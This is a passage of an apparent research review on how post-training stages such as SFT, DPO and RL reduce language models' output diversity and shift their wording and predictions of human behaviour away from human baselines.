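That explanation does not rule out RLHF as the original cause. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If OpenAI had trained some of those models with RLHF, SFT may have copied a collapse that RLHF had caused. Keeping only top-rated outputs can also make a dataset less diverse, whichever model produced them.

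In early 2023, other researchers compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. The RLHF model did not concentrate its answers on 97. With another wording, the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100. On two prompts that imitated a computer terminal, no model collapsed. The researchers concluded that the collapse came more from SFT than from RLHF. They argued that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy near its starting level, though only weakly at common penalty strengths.

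The evidence was thin, with only five random-number prompts and one story prompt. On the story prompt, text-davinci-002 had seemed to collapse onto one ending, in which the narrator leaves. The narrator also left in six of ten continuations from davinci, an older base model, but the researchers sampled those ten at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can have many options for each word and still reach the same ending every time, as in the wedding stories earlier. In several hours of experiments with Japanese waka verse, Gwern had also found that text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and forms. Token entropy is a fair measure for the random-number test, because the whole choice falls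 on one token, but that test can't show how varied a model's poems are.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, was further evidence against RLHF. The tuned model was less well calibrated than the base model, meaning that the probabilities it gave to answers were a poorer match for how often those answers were right. It tended to put too much probability on one answer. However, comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it. Researchers needed models from every stage of training to do that.

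### Comparing the stages

Kirk and colleagues made an early controlled comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. For the summarisation task, they trained one model with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used RL to train the SFT model further.

The RLHF models produced substantially less varied outputs for the same input than the SFT models did. Across different inputs, the reduction in variety was smaller and appeared only on some measures. But the RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike those in training, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts.

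The summarisation task is especially relevant because its SFT model imitated people. In the instruction-following task, the SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, so the SFT model was imitating an RLHF model. The comparison between SFT and RLHF also does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through each step of a controlled pipeline. They separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. The distinction matters in both directions. A model that picks one of sixteen plots in its opening sentence and then writes almost predictably has low average token entropy but varied stories. In creative tasks, the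 reward step was responsible for the collapse, according to a summary of this work by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Models' stories can be compared directly with people's, because many people have written stories from the same prompt. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) selected 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 human stories. They gave the models each prompt and the first 20 tokens of a human story, and generated 50 continuations per prompt. In all five model families tested, the tuned version wrote less varied stories than its base model.

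For two of these families, OLMo and OLMo 2, the developers released the model after each stage of post-training. DPO reduced diversity most and SFT less, while RLVR had little effect. MAUVE, which compares model text with human text, also fell steeply at DPO, as did recall, the share of human stories that lie close to at least some of the model's stories in embedding space. Precision, the share of the model's stories that lie close to human ones, was higher in tuned models than in base models. The tuned models therefore wrote stories that more often resembled human ones but covered less of the range of human stories.

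The base models' high MAUVE scores may be slightly inflated, because their pretraining data could include these stories. The small effect of RLVR is also weaker evidence than it looks that RLVR preserves diversity. A program can't check whether a story is good, so RLVR put little pressure on how the models wrote stories, and DPO had already removed much of the variety.

Part of the loss depends on the prompt format. The tuned models wrote more varied stories when Peeperkorn and colleagues asked them to continue a text than when they used the chat format. Another partial remedy is to combine the tuned model with its base model during sampling. This method uses nucleus sampling to select the tuned model's most probable tokens, then averages the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens. It modestly but significantly increased the diversity of stories for the same prompt in four of the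 five model families, with no loss of precision.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that model-generated book reviews and code were much less varied than the training data available for those tasks. Simple changes to sampling or prompts did not fix this, and the results suggested that the models' alignment training was the cause.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model, but they went through different training:

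- The Think models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, and used about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They then went through DPO and RLVR as well.
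- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied RL directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions, or a general mixture.

The researchers gave each model up to 817 prompts from each of 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, measured by the average embedding distance between outputs:

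| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct models started from the Think model after SFT, so the 38% in the Instruct row does not measure the effect of SFT on a base model, and the experiment never tested the broader dataset on the base model. The Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity after SFT, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%. This increase is expected if SFT moves a model towards its data, since a model that starts out narrower than the data should become more varied.

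DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to how little diversity the Think models had left. That can explain only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity from the Instruct model (37%) than from the Think model (about 11%). The preference data differed too, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the lower starting diversity.

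The effect of each stage also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the Instruct model lost 73% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT and 4% more during DPO. On CRUXEval, which asks what a program will do, it lost 9% by the end of SFT and 63% more during DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, DPO increased diversity by 21% of the base level, and RL then removed 37%.

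Other measures gave different results. The average number of effectively different outputs among the 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. But the wording of stories became more varied, with the distinct n-gram score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rising from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model. A tuned model can therefore vary its wording while telling much the same story. The base model's low n-gram score may partly reflect repetition, which is common when base models write long texts at a low temperature.

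On questions about contested values, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. According to a classifier, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they implied each other, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or mere inconsistency.

They also tested whether writing out the reasoning was itself making the Think models' answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the answer. They concluded that diversity did not recover on any task, apart from a slight increase for stories, but their detailed results don't fully support this. The finished model's diversity score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and rose by at least 80%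 for both sets of news summaries. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. On most other tasks diversity barely changed, which suggests that the narrowing there comes from what the model learned in training.

### Why direct RL preserved so much

The RL-Zero result looks like strong evidence that RL is harmless to diversity. On individual tasks, these models kept on average between 71% and 105% of the base model's diversity. They were trained without a KL penalty, and the theory in the previous section implies that such training can eventually put all the probability on a single answer.

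The RL-Zero models were still far from that point when training stopped. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. When another language model judged stories, it preferred those of most RL-Zero models to the base model's only about half the time. Because the RL-Zero models still behaved almost like the base model, they would be expected to keep its diversity.

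Stronger evidence comes from one RL-Zero model trained for longer with a reward for working code. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the average distance between its programs did not fall (0.44, compared with 0.41 for the base model). This is one model on one task, but it shows that RL can make a model far more capable without reducing the measured variety of its output.

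Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the first model rewarded for code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a narrower definition of success leaves fewer acceptable answers. The comparison covers only six models, and results differed widely between tasks, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

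RL after SFT and DPO restored a little diversity in the Think models and removed a little from the Instruct models. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of reasoning problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. During SFT, success on the first attempt improved while pass@k quickly fell, because the model's probability converged on one line of reasoning and one final answer. Later RL did not restore pass@k.

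### Separating wrong answers from real narrowing

A model's output becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, even if its correct answers stay as diverse as before. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. Training that removes only those mistakes will reduce diversity in a way that few users would mind.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated this effect on tasks with answers that a program can check. They calculated the average distance between all 16 outputs, then between the correct ones alone, using only problems with at least two correct answers. For the finished Think model on GSM8K, diversity fell by 0.121 among all outputs (from 0.172 to 0.051) and by 0.085 among correct outputs (from 0.135 to 0.050). About 70% of the loss therefore remained when they excluded wrong answers.

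Their overall estimates of this remaining share vary widely by task:

| Task | Share of the diversity loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programming problems (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, because the base model solved only a few of these problems, and those were probably easy ones. The results for code also depend on how difference is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of programs instead of their embeddings, the average distance between correct MBPP solutions fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the finished Think model.

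Reduced diversity makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points for the base model but only 0.4 for the Think model. The Think model had less room to improve, but its attempts were also so alike that the extra ones added little information. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, this method generally made the models less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

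Distinguishing the removal of errors from real narrowing is less useful if the goal is a model that also reproduces human mistakes. But the base model's mistakes may not be the ones people make, so keeping them would not necessarily make a model human-like.

### Whether people or models wrote the examples

Other models wrote the reasoning examples used to train Olmo 3's Think models, and the later SFT data also came largely from models, so the large loss of diversity during SFT does not establish that imitation in general reduces diversity. If QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 tend to answer a question the same way every time, a perfect copy of them will too. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were, so it is unclear how much of the 62% loss came from accurate imitation and how much from failing to learn the teachers' full range of answers.

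In the note *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern points out that researchers and companies widely use ChatGPT to write, rate and rewrite training data, so even models that never go through RLHF can end up imitating ChatGPT's mode collapse. A drop in diversity during SFT may therefore be a delayed effect of RLHF on the model used to prepare the data.

Three of the models that Klypa and Cherednichenko tuned, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B, had only been pretrained, so no earlier alignment training could have reduced the variety of their output. SFT therefore caused the loss of variety in these models, although the SFT examples again came mainly from an OpenAI model.

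In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested the effect of training on human examples by keeping the prompts fixed and changing who answered them. They took the prompts from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with answers written by people, and made two new versions of the data. In one, a Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt; in the other, four different models each answered a quarter. They then tuned Llama 3.1 models on each version and on the original human answers.

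The human answers averaged 79 tokens, compared with 243 for the models. They also introduced new words faster as the collection grew. The human and model answers were almost equally diverse in meaning, which is unsurprising because most of that diversity came from the questions.

This table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, tuned on answers from small models or from people. Higher perplexity means less predictable text. In the middle column, the untuned Llama model scores each tuned model's answers, and in the last column, each tuned model scores human answers it had not seen.

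| Source of the SFT answers | Perplexity of the model's own answers | Perplexity on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 |
| The same Llama model | 1.26 | 11.04 |
| Four different models | 1.38 | 6.88 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 |

Training the model on its own answers made its output slightly more predictable and made it worse at predicting people. Training on answers from four models reversed both effects. Training on human answers had by far the largest effect on both measures, and the ranking was similar for the 70-billion-parameter model. SFT on examples written by people can therefore undo some of the predictability that earlier post-training introduced.

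Even so, the model tuned on human answers still wrote much more predictable text than people do. Its answers had a perplexity of 2.68, measured with the untuned model, compared with 8.33 for real human answers. Sampling temperature may explain part of that gap. Schaffelder and Gatt generated their training data at a temperature of 0.7, and if they also tested the tuned models at 0.7, that would have made the answers more predictable.

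Perplexity also doesn't measure diversity directly, and their direct measures gave a less consistent result. They scored 100 answers to different questions on how little wording the answers shared. Human training data raised this score from 58.4 to 61.5 for the larger model but lowered it from 55.1 to 52.1 for the smaller one. Because the answers were to different questions, these scores don't show whether a model would answer the same question in more ways, which is what Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues measured.

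*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varied the diversity of generated datasets for answering questions and completing stories. Models trained on more diverse generated data had a lower test loss, but they always did worse than models trained on real data, even when the generated data was more diverse. This is probably because the generated texts varied in different ways from the real ones. For example, a dataset can contain many kinds of story without matching their proportions in human writing.

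The same problem affects training methods that spread out a model's probabilities. Klypa and Cherednichenko based their TOFU loss partly on an earlier method, GEM, which they proved is equivalent to ordinary SFT on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Training fits the sharpened copy to the data, which leaves the model's own probabilities flatter. For example, if the data contain 70% A and 30% B and the sharpening corresponds to a temperature of 0.7, the sharpened copy matches the data when the model gives A 64% and B 36%. This extra spread can offset the narrowing caused by overfitting, but it would make a model that had already learned the human split less accurate.

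### Variety among good answers

RL looks better on diversity if one counts only answers that are good enough to use. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this "effective semantic diversity" on open-ended tasks that needed no human judges. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with RL, were often less diverse on measures that ignored quality, but were more diverse than SFT and base models when quality was taken into account.

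This finding and the Olmo 3 results, in which correct answers became more alike, are compatible if the first counts different usable answers and the second averages the distances between them. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, three of which work, each using a different method. A tuned model writes 14 working programs that use five methods between them. The base model's working programs differ more on average, but the tuned model gives the user five methods instead of three.

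Which effect is larger depends on how often the base model succeeds. With 16 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the Olmo 3 base model solved only 14% of the problems, however varied its attempts were, while the finished Instruct model solved 98%. On GSM8K, where the base model got about half of its attempts right, tuning made the answers more reliable but did not give the user more kinds of solution. The base model's correct answers contained the equivalent of 1.7 different solutions, compared with 1.3 for the Think model.

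Effective diversity is a sensible goal for a developer who wants a list of story ideas or several ways to write a program, but it's the wrong goal for predicting what a group of people would write. Its quality threshold discards the dull stories and broken programs that real people produce. A base model's failures can't simply replace these, because few people would write a program that breaks off in nonsense.

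## How close the wording of tuned models is to human text

Post-training usually moves a model's wording away from human text. Tuned models use some grammatical constructions several times as often as people do and a few words more than a hundred times as often, while base models stay closer to human rates. Text from tuned models is also more predictable than human text, but few studies of surprisal show at which training stage this begins. Both SFT and preference tuning seem to contribute to overuse of particular phrases. In some models, however, post-training has made a habit of wording less common.

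### Continuing the same human texts

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

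They measured how much each continuation overlapped with a large collection of public text from before 2023. For every word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the collection, and averaged the lengths. A five-word text that occurs in full in the collection would score 3, the average of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In all five genres, the human continuations scored highest, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'.

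The human texts have an advantage on this measure because the collection may contain some of their sources. The gap between base and post-trained models is more informative, but it could partly reflect base models reproducing more memorised text.

AI-text detectors showed a much larger gap. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The base models' figures cover only selected text, because the researchers used another language model to help filter out broken continuations. The post-trained models also received their prompts in chat format, while the base models received plain text. When three post-trained models received the same plain text, their detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than the base models' rates.

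These rates measure how easily a detector can tell a text from human writing, not how human-like the text is. In a smaller comparison, a language model rated the post-trained models' continuations more fluent than the base models' about 94% of the time and more relevant about 97% of the time. Human writers usually stay on topic, so the base models' texts could pass the detectors and still be poor imitations of what a person would have written next.

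Anand and colleagues also found that part of the shift lies along a single direction in the models' internal activations. Removing this direction made most of the post-trained models much harder to detect.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Counts of grammatical features show more directly what has changed. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the result with the human author's next 500 words by counting 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how kinds of writing differ.

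GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people. It used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and passives that name no agent about half as often. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also favoured participial clauses and nominalisations, while the base versions used most features at rates close to human ones. Larger models wrote no more like people than smaller ones did.

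People change their grammar from one genre to another, but the tuned models kept to a dense, noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech.

The vocabulary showed a similar difference between base and tuned models. This table lists the three words that each model overused most, with their frequency relative to human text:

| GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Llama 3 70B (base) |
|---|---|---|
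| camaraderie (162×) | unease (63×) | bananas (31×) |
| tapestry (155×) | palpable (47×) | paperback (30×) |
| intricate (119×) | continuation (29×) | bam (26×) |

The base model's overused words seem to reflect what individual texts happened to be about. In the smaller Llama base model, the most overused word was "Deborah", largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. GPT-4o's overused words were spread across far more of its output, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts.

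Base models' text still differs from human text. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from a person or from one of the six models, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. Two of the six were base models. Even if all the errors involved their texts, the classifier would have misclassified only about 13% of base-model texts, whereas Pangram failed to flag about 91% in the other experiment. The two studies used different base models and filtering, but Reinhart and colleagues' classifier was also trained on base-model text.

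A simpler classifier, which could only add up the evidence from each feature separately, distinguished the base models from people with about 75% accuracy. More flexible classifiers did better, so the base models probably matched people fairly well on individual features but combined them in unusual ways.

Human texts differ from one another, so some difference between a model's text and a human one is normal. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, allowed for this by dividing the average difference between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between consecutive passages of human text. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises the results, base models generally came closer to human style than instruction-tuned ones, and models matched it better in English than in Czech.

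Assistants also impose their style on text that a person has written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human essays, reducing pronouns by 40–60% and increasing adjectives by 57–90%. Even when told to make minimal edits, they removed 31–56% of the pronouns. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

### Phrases that models overuse

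The overuse is more extreme in fiction. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 texts per model from creative-writing prompts and compared the frequency of each word or phrase with its frequency in human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and the word "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often. When counting phrases, they ignored common words such as "the", and found that "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do.

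The largest ratios are easy to misread because they depend on very small human frequencies. If people wrote a name once in 100 million words, a model that used it 85,513 times as often would write it about once in 1,170 words. The human frequencies for single words also came from a general word list, and invented names are more common in stories than in other text. The phrase ratios are more reliable because they compare the models with human fiction, although some of that fiction is old books from Project Gutenberg.

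Models from the same family overused similar phrases, and these phrases differed between families. This suggests that the overuse comes from a developer's data or training recipe, but the comparison didn't include base models, so it can't show when in training the overuse begins.

Paech and colleagues also built a sampling program that goes back whenever a model writes a listed phrase and makes it choose another continuation. The program could suppress about 8,000 words and phrases, and another model rated the resulting texts slightly higher than the originals, so the stories didn't need these phrases to be good. But people do sometimes write "tapestry", and a complete ban makes the model use such words less often than people do. A softer setting allows a listed word when the context makes it probable enough, for example in an essay about tapestries.

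Training unwanted phrases out of a model can make its vocabulary less varied. When Paech and colleagues used DPO to remove such phrases, Gemma's lexical diversity fell to between 74% and 92% of its original level. Their own method, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of an unwanted phrase's first token and the alternatives to that token, kept diversity between 95% and 102%.

### What surprisal shows

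Suppose that a writer G, either a person or a model, produces text and that a scoring model S computes its surprisal. The average is

average surprisal = H(G) + KL(G‖S)

The average surprisal of a text is the writer's entropy, H(G), plus the writer's KL divergence from the scoring model, just as the SFT loss is an entropy plus a KL divergence. Low surprisal can therefore mean either that the writer is predictable or that the writer resembles the scoring model. For example, suppose people and a model both have an entropy of 3 bits per token, and the divergence from the scoring model is 0.5 bits for people and 0.1 bits for the model. Human text then averages 3.5 bits and machine text 3.1, so the machine text looks more predictable even though it is equally varied.

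This matters most when the scoring model is closely related to the model that wrote the text. For example, Schaffelder and Gatt measured a large gap between Llama's answers and human ones, but part of that gap probably exists only because Llama scored both.

The gap also appears with less closely related scoring models. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested several detectors on text from assistants, including one that used older scoring models such as GPT-J and assumed that more probable text is machine-written. If one picks a GPT-4 story and a human story at random, this detector gives the GPT-4 story the higher probability 85.5% of the time. The figure was 97.1% for Llama 3 70B and 75.8% for Gemini Pro. Low average surprisal is therefore common in assistants' text, but the difference from human text varies considerably between models.

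Surprisal also varies less from token to token in machine text than in human text, as in the essays that Basani and Chen compared. In *GPT-who*, Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023) found the same for most of the models they tested, using GPT2-XL to score the text. Many of these were older models without assistant training, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, so post-training cannot be the only cause of the low variance. Sampling settings that exclude improbable tokens would also reduce it. Venkatraman and colleagues grouped the models by architecture, so their results don't isolate the effect of tuning.

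A newer experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) found smaller fluctuations in human text than in machine text. But they measured fluctuations in the entropy of the scoring model's predictions, not in the surprisal of the words that followed. They also divided the fluctuations by the text's average entropy, which tends to be higher for human text.

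The two findings are compatible. Suppose that entropy alternates between 3 and 4 bits in a human text and between 1 and 2 bits in a machine text. Both vary by one bit, but this is 29% of the average entropy for the human text and 67% for the machine text. The human text could still have the higher variance in surprisal if its writer chose improbable words more often.

Wang and colleagues also had a tuned model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, continue the same human openings with and without an explicit instruction. The relative fluctuations were larger with the instruction. For a set of news texts, average surprisal barely changed, but detectors that compare two scoring models became much less accurate. The form of the prompt can therefore change a model's statistics without further training.

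None of these surprisal studies compares a base model with its tuned version. The clearest evidence for that comparison still comes from Cao, Valiant and Liang, who found that the largest models' text had too much entropy before tuning and too little after it.

### Where the overused words come from

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward considered several possible causes of overused words, including the training data, the sampling settings and human feedback. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had Llama 3.2 3B Base and its tuned version, Instruct, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned model 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of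 these more often than the human authors did.

This strongly suggests that post-training caused the overuse, but Llama Instruct had gone through both SFT and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text with the overused words. They selected 30 pairs of generated abstracts with similar content and length, where one abstract in each pair contained many more of these words. They recruited participants from countries similar to those where technology companies often hire raters. In 4,039 judgements, participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

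If a reference model produces both versions equally often, the RL optimum described earlier produces the slightly preferred version 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01.

However, the experiment gives no evidence that raters' preferences caused the rise of "nuanced", the word whose frequency had increased most. When the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognised the word as typical of AI, which raters would have been less likely to do when developers collected the original feedback.

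Juzek and Ward thought SFT was unlikely to cause the overuse of certain words, because nobody had linked instruction tuning to it. Later evidence on "not X, but Y" makes this harder to defend. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that RLHF is probably the main cause of this phrase's overuse, but acknowledges that it infers this without comparing base and tuned models. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared them for the Mandarin equivalent. The phrase's frequency rose after SFT in all five model families tested, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version.

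They also found signs that preference data favour the construction. Preferred answers contained it 14.7% more often than rejected ones in the data for Tülu 3, and 26.5% more often in the data for OLMo 2. Three of the five reward models usually scored sentences with "not X, but Y" higher than the same sentences reordered as "Y, not X", even where the context didn't call for the contrast. One of the other two scored the reordered versions higher.

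SFT and preference tuning therefore both seem to contribute to the increase, although the comparison doesn't prove that either caused it. As with the loss of diversity, the rise during SFT could also come from the models that wrote the training examples.

An increase during tuning can bring a model closer to human text. People used the Mandarin construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, while ten of the twelve open models, base and tuned, used it fewer than 0.5 times, so the increase moved most of the tuned models towards the human rate. The five commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Peng and colleagues classified 53% of the commercial models' uses as unnecessary, compared with a third of the human ones, though they had only 33 human examples.

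Reward models offer another way to check whether preference tuning overshoots human writing. Lee and colleagues found that an existing reward model scored assistants' text higher than human text. In a random pair of one GPT-4 story and one human story, the GPT-4 story would score higher 92.8% of the time. This fits the RL objective, which has no term for similarity to human text. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) trained Llama-7B with SFT and then RLHF, using Stack Exchange answers for one task and generated answers for another. RLHF improved quality but tended to make the text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect as machine-generated.

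Developers can also train a habit away. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in text from GPT-4.1 and 9.09 in text from Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words as a base model and none after post-training. The paper attributes this drop to Meta's RLHF, but the comparison covers all of post-training, so SFT may have contributed. People do use em dashes, so a model that never uses them also differs from human writers.

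## How well tuned models predict human choices

Post-training usually makes a language model worse at predicting what people do in experiments, just as it usually moves the model's wording away from human text. Tuned models beat base models mainly on questions where most people agree, or where people behave roughly as a textbook would recommend. But training on records of human choices improves predictions, even for some experiments outside the training data. The few studies that compare SFT and RL on the same human data suggest that the outcome depends on whether RL rewards the model for guessing individual answers or for matching the proportions of answers in a group.

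### Base and tuned models on Psych-201

Binz and colleagues made their comparison with Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, with about 25.9 million responses in total. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, the stimuli and every response. The experiments include gambling tasks, economic games, memory tests, moral dilemmas and judgements about words.

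Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. Each model had to predict every response in a transcript from everything before it. The score was the negative log-likelihood of the response (lower is better).

The base model predicted human choices better than the tuned model in almost every pair. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, measures the size of the gap. Averaged over experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that developers had extended to process images. The gap appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. These results come from plain transcripts, and the tuned models did even worse with their usual chat format, so the prompt format does not explain the gap.

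The gap was also wider in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newest tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models had lower accuracy as well as worse log-likelihood. Overconfidence could explain the worse log-likelihood, which penalises it heavily, but not the lower accuracy, because a model that was only overconfident would still favour the same options. The post-trained models must often have favoured a different option from the one people chose. This fits the theory of RL, in which a reward can reverse a human majority as well as amplify it.

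The check rules out overconfidence as the only cause of the gap, but does not show how much it contributes. To estimate that, one could find the temperature at which each tuned model best fits the human responses and measure how much of the gap remains.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL, because developers usually train instruction-tuned and reasoning models with both. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the heuristics and biases that base models pick up from human text. Either RL with a reward for correctness or SFT on examples of correct reasoning could do this. Researchers could separate their effects by running the same test on Olmo 3 after each stage of its training.

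### Where tuning improves predictions

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about RLHF. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original version of OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci with an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version on subject–verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of events. The RLHF version gave significantly more human-like answers, including human-like errors, and its uncertainty closely tracked how much people's answers varied.

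This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where psycholinguistics had one of the largest declines. The age of the models may explain part of the difference, since the gap on Psych-201 was also close to zero for Qwen2. The task format may also matter, because a base model can easily misread an isolated question, while a Psych-201 transcript includes many earlier questions with a participant's answers.

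Tuning may also help on some questions and hurt on others. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions and asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers were distributed. The score is based on total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into another:

score = 100 · (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to a uniform guess)

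Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A uniform guess is off by 0.2 and scores 0. A model that predicts 60/40 is off by 0.1 and scores 50, while one that predicts 99/1 is off by 0.29 and scores −45. The benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average distance over a whole dataset, which avoids division by zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero.

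For 13 pairs of base and tuned models, Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 80% of maximum entropy, which for a question with two options is a split of about 76 to 24. The base models did better when people were more divided than that.

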